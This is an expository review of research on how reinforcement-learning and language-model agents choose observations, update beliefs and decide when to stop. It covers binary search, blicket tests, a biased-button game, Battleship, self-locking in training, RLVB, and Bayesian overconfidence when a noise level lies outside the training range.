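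The clearest result is on binary search. A target is hidden among numbered arms, and each query shows whether it lies above or below the queried arm. With 256 arms, ICPE found the target in all 100 test tasks, using 6.61 queries on average and never more than eight. The best possible average is about 6.54 if querying the target also identifies it. A list of queries fixed in advance would need at least 128 to tell every pair of neighbouring arms apart.

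On bandits with noisy payouts and a target accuracy of 90%, ICPE answered correctly about 91% of the time. It needed 7.8 queries on average with four arms and 22.2 with fourteen. Russo and colleagues compared it with Track-and-Stop and a top-two method, adaptive algorithms with strong theoretical guarantees. These needed more queries but were also correct more often, because their stopping rules are conservative, so comparing only the number of queries overstates ICPE's advantage. ICPE could also use what it had learned about the training distribution, such as the minimum gap between the two best arms.

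Another comparison agent kept ICPE's inference network but always pulled the arm most likely to be best, and its good posterior was not enough to make its queries good. It also stopped early on average, but some of its episodes ran much longer than ICPE's, and its accuracy fell below 90% when there were many arms.

In a task with images of handwritten digits, the agent chose 12 times which of an image's 36 patches to uncover, then named the digit. Here the inference network was a classifier already trained on complete images.

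| Method | Accuracy | Average number of patches uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| ICPE | 91% | 10.1 |
| Deep CMAB, a Bayesian neural network | 66% | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 25% | 10.4 |

Deep CMAB uncovered fewer patches than ICPE, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. Random choice uncovered slightly more patches than ICPE, so ICPE's higher accuracy than random choice must come from which patches it chose. ICPE's choices also varied more from digit to digit than the other methods' choices, as one would expect if earlier patches influenced later choices.

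### Blickets and imitated experiments

Earlier work on trained agents borrowed the blicket detector test from developmental psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it, and the player has to work out which objects are blickets. *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) simulates the test with nine objects, of which one to four are blickets. A single blicket is enough to light the machine. After four random demonstrations, the agent has up to ten steps to test sets of objects and identify the blickets.

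| Player | Episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Exact inference, random tests | 34% |
| Exact inference, tests the single most uncertain object | 84% |
| Tests untried objects one at a time, without combining the results | 44% |
| Best agent trained by reinforcement learning | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |
| People | 98% |

Exact inference helped little when the tests were badly chosen. The best trained agent, a recurrent network, usually put three to five objects on the machine in its early tests. Such tests reveal little because a large group nearly always contains a blicket. If three of the nine objects are blickets and there is no other evidence, testing four objects gains 0.53 bits, compared with 0.92 for one object and 0.98 for two. The trained agent scored close to the simple agent that tested untried objects one at a time, regardless of earlier results.

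*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can learn to experiment just by imitating recorded experiments. The environment had five variables, some of which influenced others. The agent could first change each variable once and observe the effects, then had to maximise a variable named by a cue. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E. In the tests, D did influence E, and the agent still discovered this through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the best possible reward.

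This is good evidence that the agent used its results adaptively, but the experiments followed a schedule. The expert in the recordings started with a random variable and then went through the rest in order. In a version that Lampinen and colleagues call adaptive, a cue marked which five of the ten variables mattered. The agent learned to test only those five, even for combinations absent from training. However, the cue arrived before the first experiment, so the agent could choose all its tests without considering any result.

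Later work has looked more closely at the choice of tests. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), language models alternate for 45 turns between guessing the rule of a blicket machine and testing objects. The paper measures bias towards confirming the current guess by comparing how many tests fit it with how many conflict with it. Because the number of turns is fixed, the study doesn't test how models decide when to stop.

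In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and language models choose their tests and decide when to stop. The task had four objects and a machine that needed either any one of the right objects or all of them together. This gives 32 possible explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty. A test that reduces the remaining explanations from N to M gains log₂(N/M) bits.

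Samiei and colleagues interpret the steep fall in the number of remaining explanations over the first few tests as a sign that exploration was not random. Without a random tester for comparison, this is weak evidence of strategy, because random tests also cause a steep fall. If all 32 explanations are equally likely, a randomly chosen first test gains about 0.9 bits on average, while the best possible test gains 1.0.

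Their control groups are more informative. Some participants only watched the tests and outcomes of someone who had chosen freely. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups saw the same evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whoever picked the tests, so better evidence can't explain the difference. Participants in a third group proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. This condition does more than remove control over the evidence, because the outcomes would have misled anyone who took them for the results of their own proposals.

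*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026) summarises the earlier blicket research more pessimistically, concluding that no system tested so far could revise its set of hypotheses when that set proved inadequate. Language models look better at the task itself in Samiei and colleagues' results. When the rule required all the right objects, GPT-5 (2025) found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, while 34 of 51 people did so. Samiei and colleagues also report that "top" human participants did better than any model on this rule, but those participants were selected for their perfect accuracy.

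### Tests that a fixed schedule fails

A high average score doesn't prove that an agent adapts its queries to what it has observed, because a fixed schedule is sometimes optimal. Russo and colleagues trained ICPE on bandits with noiseless payouts and exactly as many pulls as arms. It learned, without being told to, to pull every arm once, and it almost always found the best one. A program that pulled the arms in numerical order would have done as well.

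To tell an adaptive agent from one that follows a fixed query routine, an experimenter has to change the conditions so that a different query becomes best. The experimenter should vary the penalty for observing, because an adaptive agent makes fewer queries when the penalty is higher. The experimenter should also vary the reliability of each source and include some early observations that make the usual next query pointless.

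The table compares the average return of the best policy in the oracle bandit with that of an agent that always asks first and uses the answer perfectly. The agent can see the price of asking and how reliable the oracle is. Episodes last six pulls, except in the last row, which covers the five pulls left after a forced first pull.

| Condition | Best policy | Return of best policy | Return of always asking |
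|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Ask, then pull the target | 25.55 | 25.55 |
| Asking costs 15 more | Search without asking | 14.40 | 10.55 |
| The oracle's answer is random | Search without asking | 14.40 | 11.55 |
| The forced first pull finds the target | Keep pulling the target | 25.00 | 20.55 |

The two policies are identical in the original task and clearly different in the other conditions, but a combined average can hide this. If the penalty for asking is 15 higher in one episode out of twenty and the rest are unchanged, the best policy averages 24.99 and the schedule 24.80. The experimenter therefore has to report the results for each condition separately. The changed conditions should also occur during training. Otherwise, an agent might fail because it has never encountered an unreliable oracle or a high penalty for asking, even if its queries are adaptive under familiar conditions.

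ICPE has passed versions of two of these tests. In one bandit, the average payout of a "magic" arm revealed which other arm was best. The noisier Russo and colleagues made this arm, the less noisy they made the others. ICPE used the magic arm less when it was noisier, and its number of queries stayed close to the theoretical minimum. However, if the researchers trained a separate network for each noise level, the result shows that training adjusts the queries to a source's reliability, not that one network can judge reliability within an episode.

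In another task, each magic arm in a chain revealed the next, and the last revealed the best arm. In one episode with two magic arms, ICPE pulled arm 0 and received 0.4, so it pulled arm 4. That paid 0.9, and ICPE stopped, having identified arm 9 as the best without pulling it. With longer chains, it tried arms until it found a magic one, then followed the chain from there. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* reports that ICPE needed fewer queries than a rule that always maximised the immediate information gain about the best arm. This is probably because an early magic arm mainly reveals which arm to pull next, and the rule undervalues that information.

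Another control is to replay the queries from one episode in another with a different hidden state, and let the agent answer from the new results. Replaying does not affect the accuracy of an agent that follows a fixed schedule, since it would have made the same queries anyway, but an adaptive agent should do worse. In binary search with 256 arms, seven replayed queries can distinguish at most 15 groups of possible targets, so even perfect inference would find the target only about 6% of the time.

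## How language-model agents gather and use evidence

Unlike the small networks discussed so far, a language model learns from a vast collection of text before any reinforcement learning, so nobody can write down its training prior. Researchers can still compare it with Bayes' rule by describing a small task in words and computing the exact posterior themselves. A language model can also state its beliefs before it acts, so researchers can compare the posterior, the stated belief and the action at each step.

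### Poor evidence and poor conclusions

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and language models a game with four buttons, A to D. Each press shows red or green. One button, chosen at random, shows red 90% of the time, and the other three do so 50% of the time. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the biased button. Only the final answer counts. In each round the game blocks up to three buttons, which helps distinguish a player who follows the evidence from one who presses a favourite button out of habit.

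Every button starts with a probability of 25%. If A shows red, the probability that A is the biased button becomes

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.225 / 0.6 = 37.5%

and each of the others falls to about 21%. If A shows green instead, its probability falls to 6.25%. Green results are the stronger evidence. Three reds in a row raise A to 66%, and a single green after them brings it back down to 28%.

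Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best policy exactly, by working backwards from the end of the game. The best press is always the available button with the highest posterior, and the best answer is the most probable button. This policy is right 67.8% of the time, averaged over the lengths of the game. (An earlier version of the study, which the conference ICML lists for 2026 as *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, has the same main findings.)

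To find out where an agent loses performance, the researchers keep the evidence it gathered but replace its final answer with the most probable button given that evidence. The sampling loss is the best policy's success rate minus this corrected agent's. The inference loss is the corrected agent's success rate minus the real agent's.

In a game with two presses and no blocked buttons, the best policy is to press any button, press it again if it shows red, and otherwise try another. This policy is right 44% of the time. An agent that always presses A and then B, answers A if A showed red, and otherwise guesses at random would be right 32.5% of the time. If it made the same presses but gave the most probable answer, it would be right 40% of the time. The agent therefore loses 4 percentage points through its choice of presses (sampling loss) and 7.5 through its choice of answer (inference loss).

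The separation isn't perfect, because the best press depends on the posterior. An agent that updates its beliefs wrongly will also press the wrong buttons, and that error counts as sampling loss. The task also doesn't test whether an agent can calculate the value of information, since pressing the button that currently looks most likely is always best.

The 46 people who completed all their games were right about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Several models matched or beat people at inference when they could write out long reasoning before each choice. But every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and setting.

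Eight models played with both little and extended reasoning, and extended reasoning reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Invalid choices, such as pressing a blocked button, could add to a model's loss, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded games with invalid presses (reductions of 10.4 and 3.9 points). The gap also did not arise because the models reasoned less about their presses. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for the presses and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

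For example, GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons with a posterior probability of about 25% throughout the game, as if it were ignoring the results. The button it named as its answer after 15 presses had an average posterior of 52%. With extended reasoning, these figures rose to 61% for presses and 80% for answers.

The researchers also fitted a model of behaviour to measure whether an agent gives too much weight to early or late evidence. In one game, the posterior switched from favouring C to favouring A about halfway through. In the fitted model, gpt-oss-20b followed the switch when it used extended reasoning. With little reasoning, it continued to favour C, a persistent preference for early evidence that clearly departs from Bayes' rule.

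GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b all date from August 2025, so the comparison with people doesn't establish how well the best models of late 2026 choose their presses.

### Better questions are not enough

In the four-button game, models with extended reasoning drew conclusions well but chose evidence less well. Weaker models can have the opposite problem. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the board game Battleship in which a "captain" looks for hidden ships on an eight-by-eight grid. The captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions.

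The researchers wrote a program that keeps a weighted sample of the boards that fit the evidence so far. It can take over any of the captain's three tasks: picking the most informative of several questions the language model proposes, firing at the square most likely to contain a ship, and deciding whether to ask or shoot. It asks a question if the expected chance of a hit afterwards, multiplied by 0.95, is greater than the chance of a hit now.

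Two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, had been getting useful answers but didn't use them to choose good shots. Better questions alone raised their scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program took over all three tasks, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, both above the 0.72 that GPT-5 scored without help.

They also timed their questions badly, using nearly all 15 early in the game. GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight and kept some for later, when they could use the results of earlier shots to decide what to ask. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly when the program chose its questions or shots.

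### Why reward may not teach good questions

Even if the policy with the highest reward asks the right questions, training may not find it, because the reward may barely change when the agent's questions improve.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, and only one question can distinguish them. The agent asks it with probability q, and otherwise asks something useless. When it receives the informative answer, it uses it correctly with probability u. In all other cases, it guesses. Its chance of a correct diagnosis is then

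J = ½ + ½qu

If q and u are both 0.1, doubling q raises the success rate by only half a percentage point, from 50.5% to 51%. If u is 0.9, the same improvement in questioning adds 4.5 points. Likewise, learning to use the answers brings little reward if the agent seldom asks the useful question, so an agent that is bad at both gets only a weak signal to improve at either.

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this situation "self-locking". They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, it inferred a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. In the other, MediQ, it questioned a simulated patient and chose among possible answers to a medical question. Reward rose during training, but the model's questions did not become more informative,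 and it got only slightly better at using the replies.

The researchers then kept the questions and replies the same but used a better reasoner, either a hand-written rule or a stronger language model, to update the beliefs. Question quality correlated much more strongly with the final reward. This supports the claim that good questions had been valuable all along, but the model's poor updating had hidden their value.

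In another test, the researchers replaced every reply from the patient in MediQ with "Unknown".

| MediQ accuracy | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Real replies | 41.25% | 61.00% |
| Every reply "Unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% |

Training improved accuracy by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without any information from the patient. The model had therefore learned mainly to make better guesses from the initial description of the case. It also became more likely to keep its first judgement.

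Zou and colleagues prove a bound that resembles the simple model. In one training step, the agent's questions improve by an amount at most proportional to how well it currently updates its beliefs. Its updating improves by an amount at most proportional to a weighted sum of its current abilities at asking questions and updating beliefs. An agent that starts out bad at both therefore needs a minimum number of training steps to escape. This minimum grows only logarithmically as the initial questions get worse, so the theorem shows that escape can be slow, but not that the agent is stuck permanently. To remedy this, they adjust the training signal for each question according to whether the reply contained anything new, and likewise for each belief update. This improved performance by up to 60% across seven datasets.

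Useless questions can also make it harder for an agent to learn from good ones. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that begins well, loses track of the problem and then asks many pointless questions before failing. Ordinary training may penalise the good early questions along with the rest of the episode. The paper's method, T3, ends a training episode when progress seems to have stalled. In a number-guessing game, for example, it stops as soon as the agent makes a guess that contradicts earlier feedback.

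With GRPO, a common training algorithm, T3 raised the success rate in this game from 61% to 91%. With GSPO, another algorithm, the rate rose from 96% to nearly 100%, so the size of the problem depends on the algorithm. These gains show that long, useless endings interfere with learning, but because T3 controls when the agent stops, they don't show that the agent has learned when to stop.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning does help

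Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model a search tool and questions that need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

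A question counted as solvable if the model answered it correctly in at least one of 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of search. The original model could solve 77 of 100 questions, and the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, could solve 73.

The improvement from 77 to 81 is weak evidence by itself. Reinforcement learning made five questions solvable and one unsolvable, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence, since nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

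Zhai and colleagues found that the improvement came mostly from how the model combined the information it retrieved, rather than from what it searched for. This agrees with the finding that reward for the final answer does little to improve an agent's questions. The two studies differ on whether that reward improves the use of evidence, which may be because their tasks differ. In a two-step search, the first result often contains the name needed for the second search, which makes the result easy to use. In addition, the original model could already solve about three quarters of the questions, so it did not start in the situation that the self-locking theorem describes.

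### Learning when to stop

Another possible result of training on reward is a fixed routine. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins by testing whether a language model can judge if an observation is worth the reward it gives up, when it has all the necessary numbers. A prize is in one of three boxes, and the agent knows the probability for each. It can guess, or it can check a box first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a factor γ.

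Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 0.5, guessing immediately earns 0.60 on average, while checking the likeliest box first earns 0.45. If γ is 0.8, checking first is better, earning 0.74. The model Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without reasoning, it followed the policy in only 20%. When it could reason but didn't have the probabilities, it followed the policy in 23%, though no agent could reliably do so without those numbers.

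As the paper describes it, the reference policy checks boxes until one has a probability greater than γ. This rule is good but not always the best. If three boxes have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and γ is 0.5, the policy would check a box and earn an average of 0.35, while guessing immediately would earn an average of 0.40.

In a more realistic task, the model had to write code to read a data file of unknown format, with the file's name hinting at the format. The model could run small tests that each revealed one feature of the format, or try the whole program immediately. Tests and attempts both reduced the final reward, and the relative size of these penalties varied. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty for an attempt was small. When its prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, during training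 and afterwards, it continued to adapt its choice to the penalties. Its average reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259, so always testing first had not reduced the reward much.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

An agent may commit to an answer even when its stated probabilities indicate that the evidence is insufficient. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested this with questions that could not be settled from the information shown. As models received more fabricated evidence, the share of cases in which they committed to an answer rose by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved away from 50% by only about 3 points. Checking only the stated probabilities would have missed the change in behaviour.

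The models could use evidence well when it settled the question. On matched questions of that kind, 12 frontier models made only one error in 859 answers. But they also answered when they should have declined.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" to mean an agent's early settling on an interpretation that prevents useful revision. Running the agent several times and comparing the answers may not reveal the problem, since an agent can be consistently and confidently wrong.

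It is also hard to know whether a written statement guides an action or merely comes before it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and measured how probable each action would be if they had to choose immediately. The average probability of the action they eventually chose had risen from 0.35 to 0.92 before the text first mentioned an action as a decision. In 753 decisions with an identifiable written commitment, the preference had nearly always settled before the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled.

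### Rewarding actions that fit the evidence

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), a training method meant to close the gap between agents' stated beliefs and their actions. RLVB uses a simulator that specifies how each possible hidden answer would affect the observations, so it can compute the exact posterior at every step.

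In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, there is a 50% chance that it is under cup 2 and a 50% chance that it is under cup 4. If the agent then guesses cup 4, a reward for the final answer would be either 1 or 0, depending on luck. RLVB instead gives the guess a reward of about −7.4 whether or not it is right, and gives lifting another cup a reward of about zero.

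These numbers come from a teacher program that acts on the exact posterior b. It compares the value of the best answer with the value of the best further observation, which it finds by looking ahead. If Δ is the first value minus the second, the teacher answers with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

where a smaller τ makes it more decisive. The value of an answer takes into account how probable the answer is, how much time has passed, and how often the agent's own answers have been right with similar evidence. If π*(u|b) is the probability that the teacher would take action u, the agent's reward for that action is

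R = log π*(u|b)

An action the teacher would almost certainly take earns a reward near zero, and one it would almost never take earns a large negative reward.

Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". For each history, the agent produces several alternative turns, each containing this line and an action, and training makes the turns with above-average rewards more likely. Training therefore affects both the line and the action, although the reward does not depend on the line.

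Sin and colleagues trained three models that process images and text: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. They used three benchmarks:

- HiddenGames has seven tasks, including Minesweeper and the cups. The models trained on these tasks, and the researchers tested them on new games.
- Pro-Worlds has 15 visual puzzles in which the agent moves a small window over a larger scene before choosing an answer. The models never trained on it.
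- RoboQuest has ten tasks in which a simulated robot searches kitchens, for example to find an odd parcel by weighing. The models never trained on it, and it has no exact posterior.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended with a correct answer, averaged over the three models. The second column of figures is for models trained with GRPO on the reward for the final answer. The third is for models that also had a language-model judge, which could see the true answer and scored their beliefs.

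| Benchmark | Untrained | Final-answer reward | Final-answer reward and judge | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7 | 26.8 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4 | 15.1 | 20.4 | 30.2 |
| RoboQuest | 34.7 | 32.0 | 49.1 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved all three models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1 percentage points on average. GRPO on the final-answer reward lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. One reason is that GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. This still happened in 19% to 53% of comparisons after 50 updates. A weakness of the judge's reward is that, when two cups are equally likely, it favors a belief that names only the correct one, even though the evidence doesn't support that belief.

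### What the training changed

RLVB could have helped by improving the agents' beliefs, their choice of observations, or how they used their beliefs to decide when to answer. Sin and colleagues replayed every test episode to separate these explanations. They counted the evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%, or, in RoboQuest, when the agent had met all the evidence requirements. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and those in the first row also cover the three benchmarks.

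| Measure | Untrained | RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when the evidence was insufficient and the belief line named several answers | 3.2–67.9% | 0.1–2.2% |
| Belief line exactly right, HiddenGames | 46.8–48.4% | 41.0–60.3% |
| Belief line exactly right, Pro-Worlds | 75.7–82.4% | 69.3–75.0% |
| Gain in the correct answer's posterior from the first observation, HiddenGames | 15.6 points | 14.8 points |
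| Gain in the correct answer's posterior from the first observation, Pro-Worlds | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

The first row shows by far the largest change. Before training, the models often wrote that several answers were possible and then gave one anyway, despite instructions to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. After training, they almost never did this. But their observations were no more informative than before, and their beliefs were not consistently more accurate.

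Comparing beliefs over all turns slightly understates the accuracy of the trained agents' beliefs, because these agents continue for longer and reach more complicated situations. In situations that all the agents reached and where several answers remained possible, the trained agents' belief lines were exactly right more often for every model, on both HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds. Beliefs therefore improved somewhat, mainly because the agents became less likely to rule out answers too early. Acting on the belief line still explained most of the fall in premature answers: 53% to 83% on the cups and two similar tasks, about four fifths on RoboQuest and nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds.

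The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. On the five HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, training raised accuracy by about 18 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, but the trained agents were less accurate than the untrained ones at the same level of evidence, which took away 8.5 points. On RoboQuest, more evidence added 31.8 points, and accuracy at the same level of evidence hardly changed.

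Rewarding the beliefs directly did not work as well. When Sin and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for the accuracy of its belief line, it scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model with a belief line. Its accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. When they added this reward to the reward for actions, two of the three models got the belief line exactly right more often on HiddenGames, but the change did not raise accuracy for any of them.

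The reward for actions could in principle have improved the choice of observations too, but it penalized bad observations only slightly. In the key-finding game in HiddenGames, a useless observation scored only about 0.2 lower than the best one, while a premature answer typically scored several points lower. In the cup task, lifting any new cup is equally informative, so the agent could not learn to choose better cups. In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the teacher rejected useless observations. The share of useful observations rose from 21% to 28% on the training tasks but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks.

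Learning to wait also increased two kinds of failure. The trained agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models. Nearly all of the trained agents' unanswered episodes were in Minesweeper, where they kept making moves that revealed nothing new. Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of all episodes to 10–15%, mostly because the agents gathered enough evidence more often and then misread it.

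A simpler remedy would be to ask the agent to check its evidence before accepting its first answer. When Sin and colleagues tried this with the untrained models, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. On the cups and similar tasks, the models usually repeated their first answer.

The belief line and the action may match closely because both come from an internal estimate that the model forms before it writes either, as the evidence about early action preferences suggests. The match therefore does not prove that the line causes the action. An experimenter could test whether it does by changing "Possible: cups 2, 4" to "Possible: cup 4" just before the agent acts. If the agent then answered cup 4 instead of lifting another cup, the line would be influencing its decision.

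RLVB also tests only a simple form of Bayesian updating. Observations in its training tasks are never noisy, so each one either rules out an answer or leaves it possible. If all answers were equally likely at the start, a list of the remaining ones is enough to express the posterior. Such a list could not show whether an answer's probability was 90% or 73%, and the training never required the agents to judge how reliable an observation was.

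## What a Bayesian agent should do with an unseen parameter

Suppose an agent learns to judge how reliable its observations are, then becomes overconfident when given a noisier sensor than any in training. A perfect Bayesian agent whose prior is the training distribution would become overconfident too, so this failure does not show that the agent never learned Bayesian updating. To interpret the failure, one first has to work out what Bayes' rule predicts from that prior.

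### What "unseen" can mean

The word "unseen" covers several kinds of change, and the game of guessing a sign from noisy readings can illustrate them. In training, the noise level σ lies between 0.3 and 1.2.

The mildest change is to a value inside the training range that did not come up in training. A prior spread over the whole range already covers it. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that, for a network trained on coins with uniformly random biases, a bias that never occurred is not really a new task. The agent can still be miscalibrated at any single value. At σ = 1.2 it is at least as confident as an agent told the noise level, because every other level it considers is quieter, and at σ = 0.3 it is never more confident. These errors balance out over the training distribution and shrink as evidence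 about σ accumulates.

A value outside the range, such as σ = 1.5, has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior settles near the distribution allowed by the prior that is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, that distribution has σ = 1.2.

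Some parameters never vary in training. The readings in the guessing game always centre on +1 or −1. Suppose they centre on +0.5 or −0.5 in a test, with σ = 1. The Bayesian agent has no hypothesis for a weaker signal, so it attributes the mismatch to extra noise and settles on a σ of about 1.12. In the long run, its log-odds for the correct sign grow by 0.70 per reading on average, when the evidence supports only 0.50. Combinations of parameter values can also be new. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a simulator that varies friction only while gravity is 1, and gravity only while friction is 1. An episode with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values, but the training prior gives the pair zero probability.

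An episode can run longer than those in training without involving a new parameter value. The guessing game lasts ten steps in training, but if the sign and the noise level stay fixed, the same formula for the posterior applies to an eleventh reading. The prior over σ therefore doesn't justify a network's beliefs getting worse after step ten. This conclusion assumes that the process continues as before, since the training data also fit a world in which the sign changes after ten steps.

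A change in structure is usually the most serious, because the agent's model may be wrong at every parameter value. Suppose the sensor sticks and repeats its first reading, 0.8, twice. A Bayesian agent that treats the three readings as independent infers from their agreement that the noise is low, and becomes 99.9% sure that the sign is positive. An agent that knew about the fault would count them as one reading and be about 94% sure.

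### Why the agent must be overconfident

Take again the readings 0.8 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1, and let the true noise level be 1.5. An agent told this is 73% sure that the sign is positive. An agent that has only the training prior must consider every σ from 0.3 to 1.2. At any one of these levels, its confidence would be

P(z=+1|x,σ) = 1/(1 + e^(−2.2/σ²))

This falls as σ rises. The agent's overall confidence is the average of these values, weighted by its posterior for σ:

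P(z=+1|x) = ∫ P(z=+1|x,σ) p(σ|x) dσ

An average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, which is the one at σ = 1.2. So

P(z=+1|x) ≥ 1/(1 + e^(−2.2/1.44)) = 82%

For any prior confined to the training range and any readings that sum to 1.1, the agent's confidence cannot fall below what it would be at σ = 1.2. Its confidence is above this minimum if all noise levels in the range are equally probable at the start, as in Xiao's training. It is then 96% after readings of 0.8 and 0.3, because readings so close together suggest low noise, and 87% after 2.6 and −1.5.

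The error also affects when the agent stops. After observing 0.8 and 0.3, the agent with the training prior expects a payoff of 0.92 from guessing now and 0.90 from waiting once and then guessing, so on this comparison it guesses. When σ is 1.5, the expected payoffs are actually 0.45 and 0.54. The agent therefore loses 0.09 on average compared with waiting, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

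More readings do not remove the overconfidence. As the posterior for σ approaches 1.2, the agent's log-odds remain too large by a factor of (1.5/1.2)², or 1.56. When the informed agent is 90% sure, this agent is at least 97% sure. It will still identify the sign eventually, because the log-odds of both agents grow without limit. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes the general case, in which a Bayesian with a wrong model may identify the right quantity but state a level of confidence that is arbitrarily far off.

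Noise below the training range causes the opposite error, underconfidence, but this does little harm. At σ = 0.2, the first reading has the wrong sign in fewer than one in a million episodes, so an underconfident agent is likely to lose at most the small penalty for waiting.

### Two reference agents

A test outside the training range therefore needs two references: a Bayesian agent with the training prior and one told the true parameter. A trained network that does worse than the informed agent may still be updating as a Bayesian, because the agent with the training prior does worse too. In the example, exact inference from the training prior gives 96% confidence, so the prior does not explain the error of a network that is 99% sure.

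Success does not prove Bayesian updating either. A network that always assumed a noise level of 1.5 would be 73% sure and match the informed agent exactly, without learning anything about the noise in that episode. Testing it inside the range would reveal this, because at σ = 0.5 it would still be 73% sure after the same readings, while an agent told the noise level would be more than 99.9% sure.

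*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) compares a transformer with two reference agents. The transformer makes predictions for a regression problem after seeing 20 example datasets from related problems. The coefficients of all these problems scatter around a common mean, which in training lies between −8 and 8. One agent is given this mean, and the other infers it from the example datasets using the training prior. When the mean was inside the training range, the transformer closely matched the second agent. When the mean was outside that range and there were few data on the new problem, the transformer's predictions were closer than the second agent's to those of the agent given the mean.

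Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transformer can extrapolate to new priors. If so, it did better by departing from exact inference with its training prior. They expected the informed agent to do best, the inferring agent next and the network last, but this ranking holds only when the prior is right.

### Whether the rule should transfer

One may object that this standard is too lenient, because a statistician who had only seen noise with σ below 1.2 could still handle σ = 1.5. On this view, an agent reasons in a Bayesian way only if it has learned a rule that works with any prior and noise level it is given, and a network that fails at 1.5 has learned something narrower.

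The statistician succeeds because she knows the Gaussian formula, which gives the likelihood of a reading at any σ. Bayes' rule specifies only how to combine a prior with likelihoods, so the likelihood at an unseen noise level has to come from somewhere else. Episodes with σ up to 1.2 fit the Gaussian formula, but they equally fit a sensor whose errors become lopsided above 1.2. To choose between these, the agent needs a designer's model, wider training or a built-in tendency to learn some formulas rather than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that there is no reason to expect a policy from standard reinforcement learning to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values.

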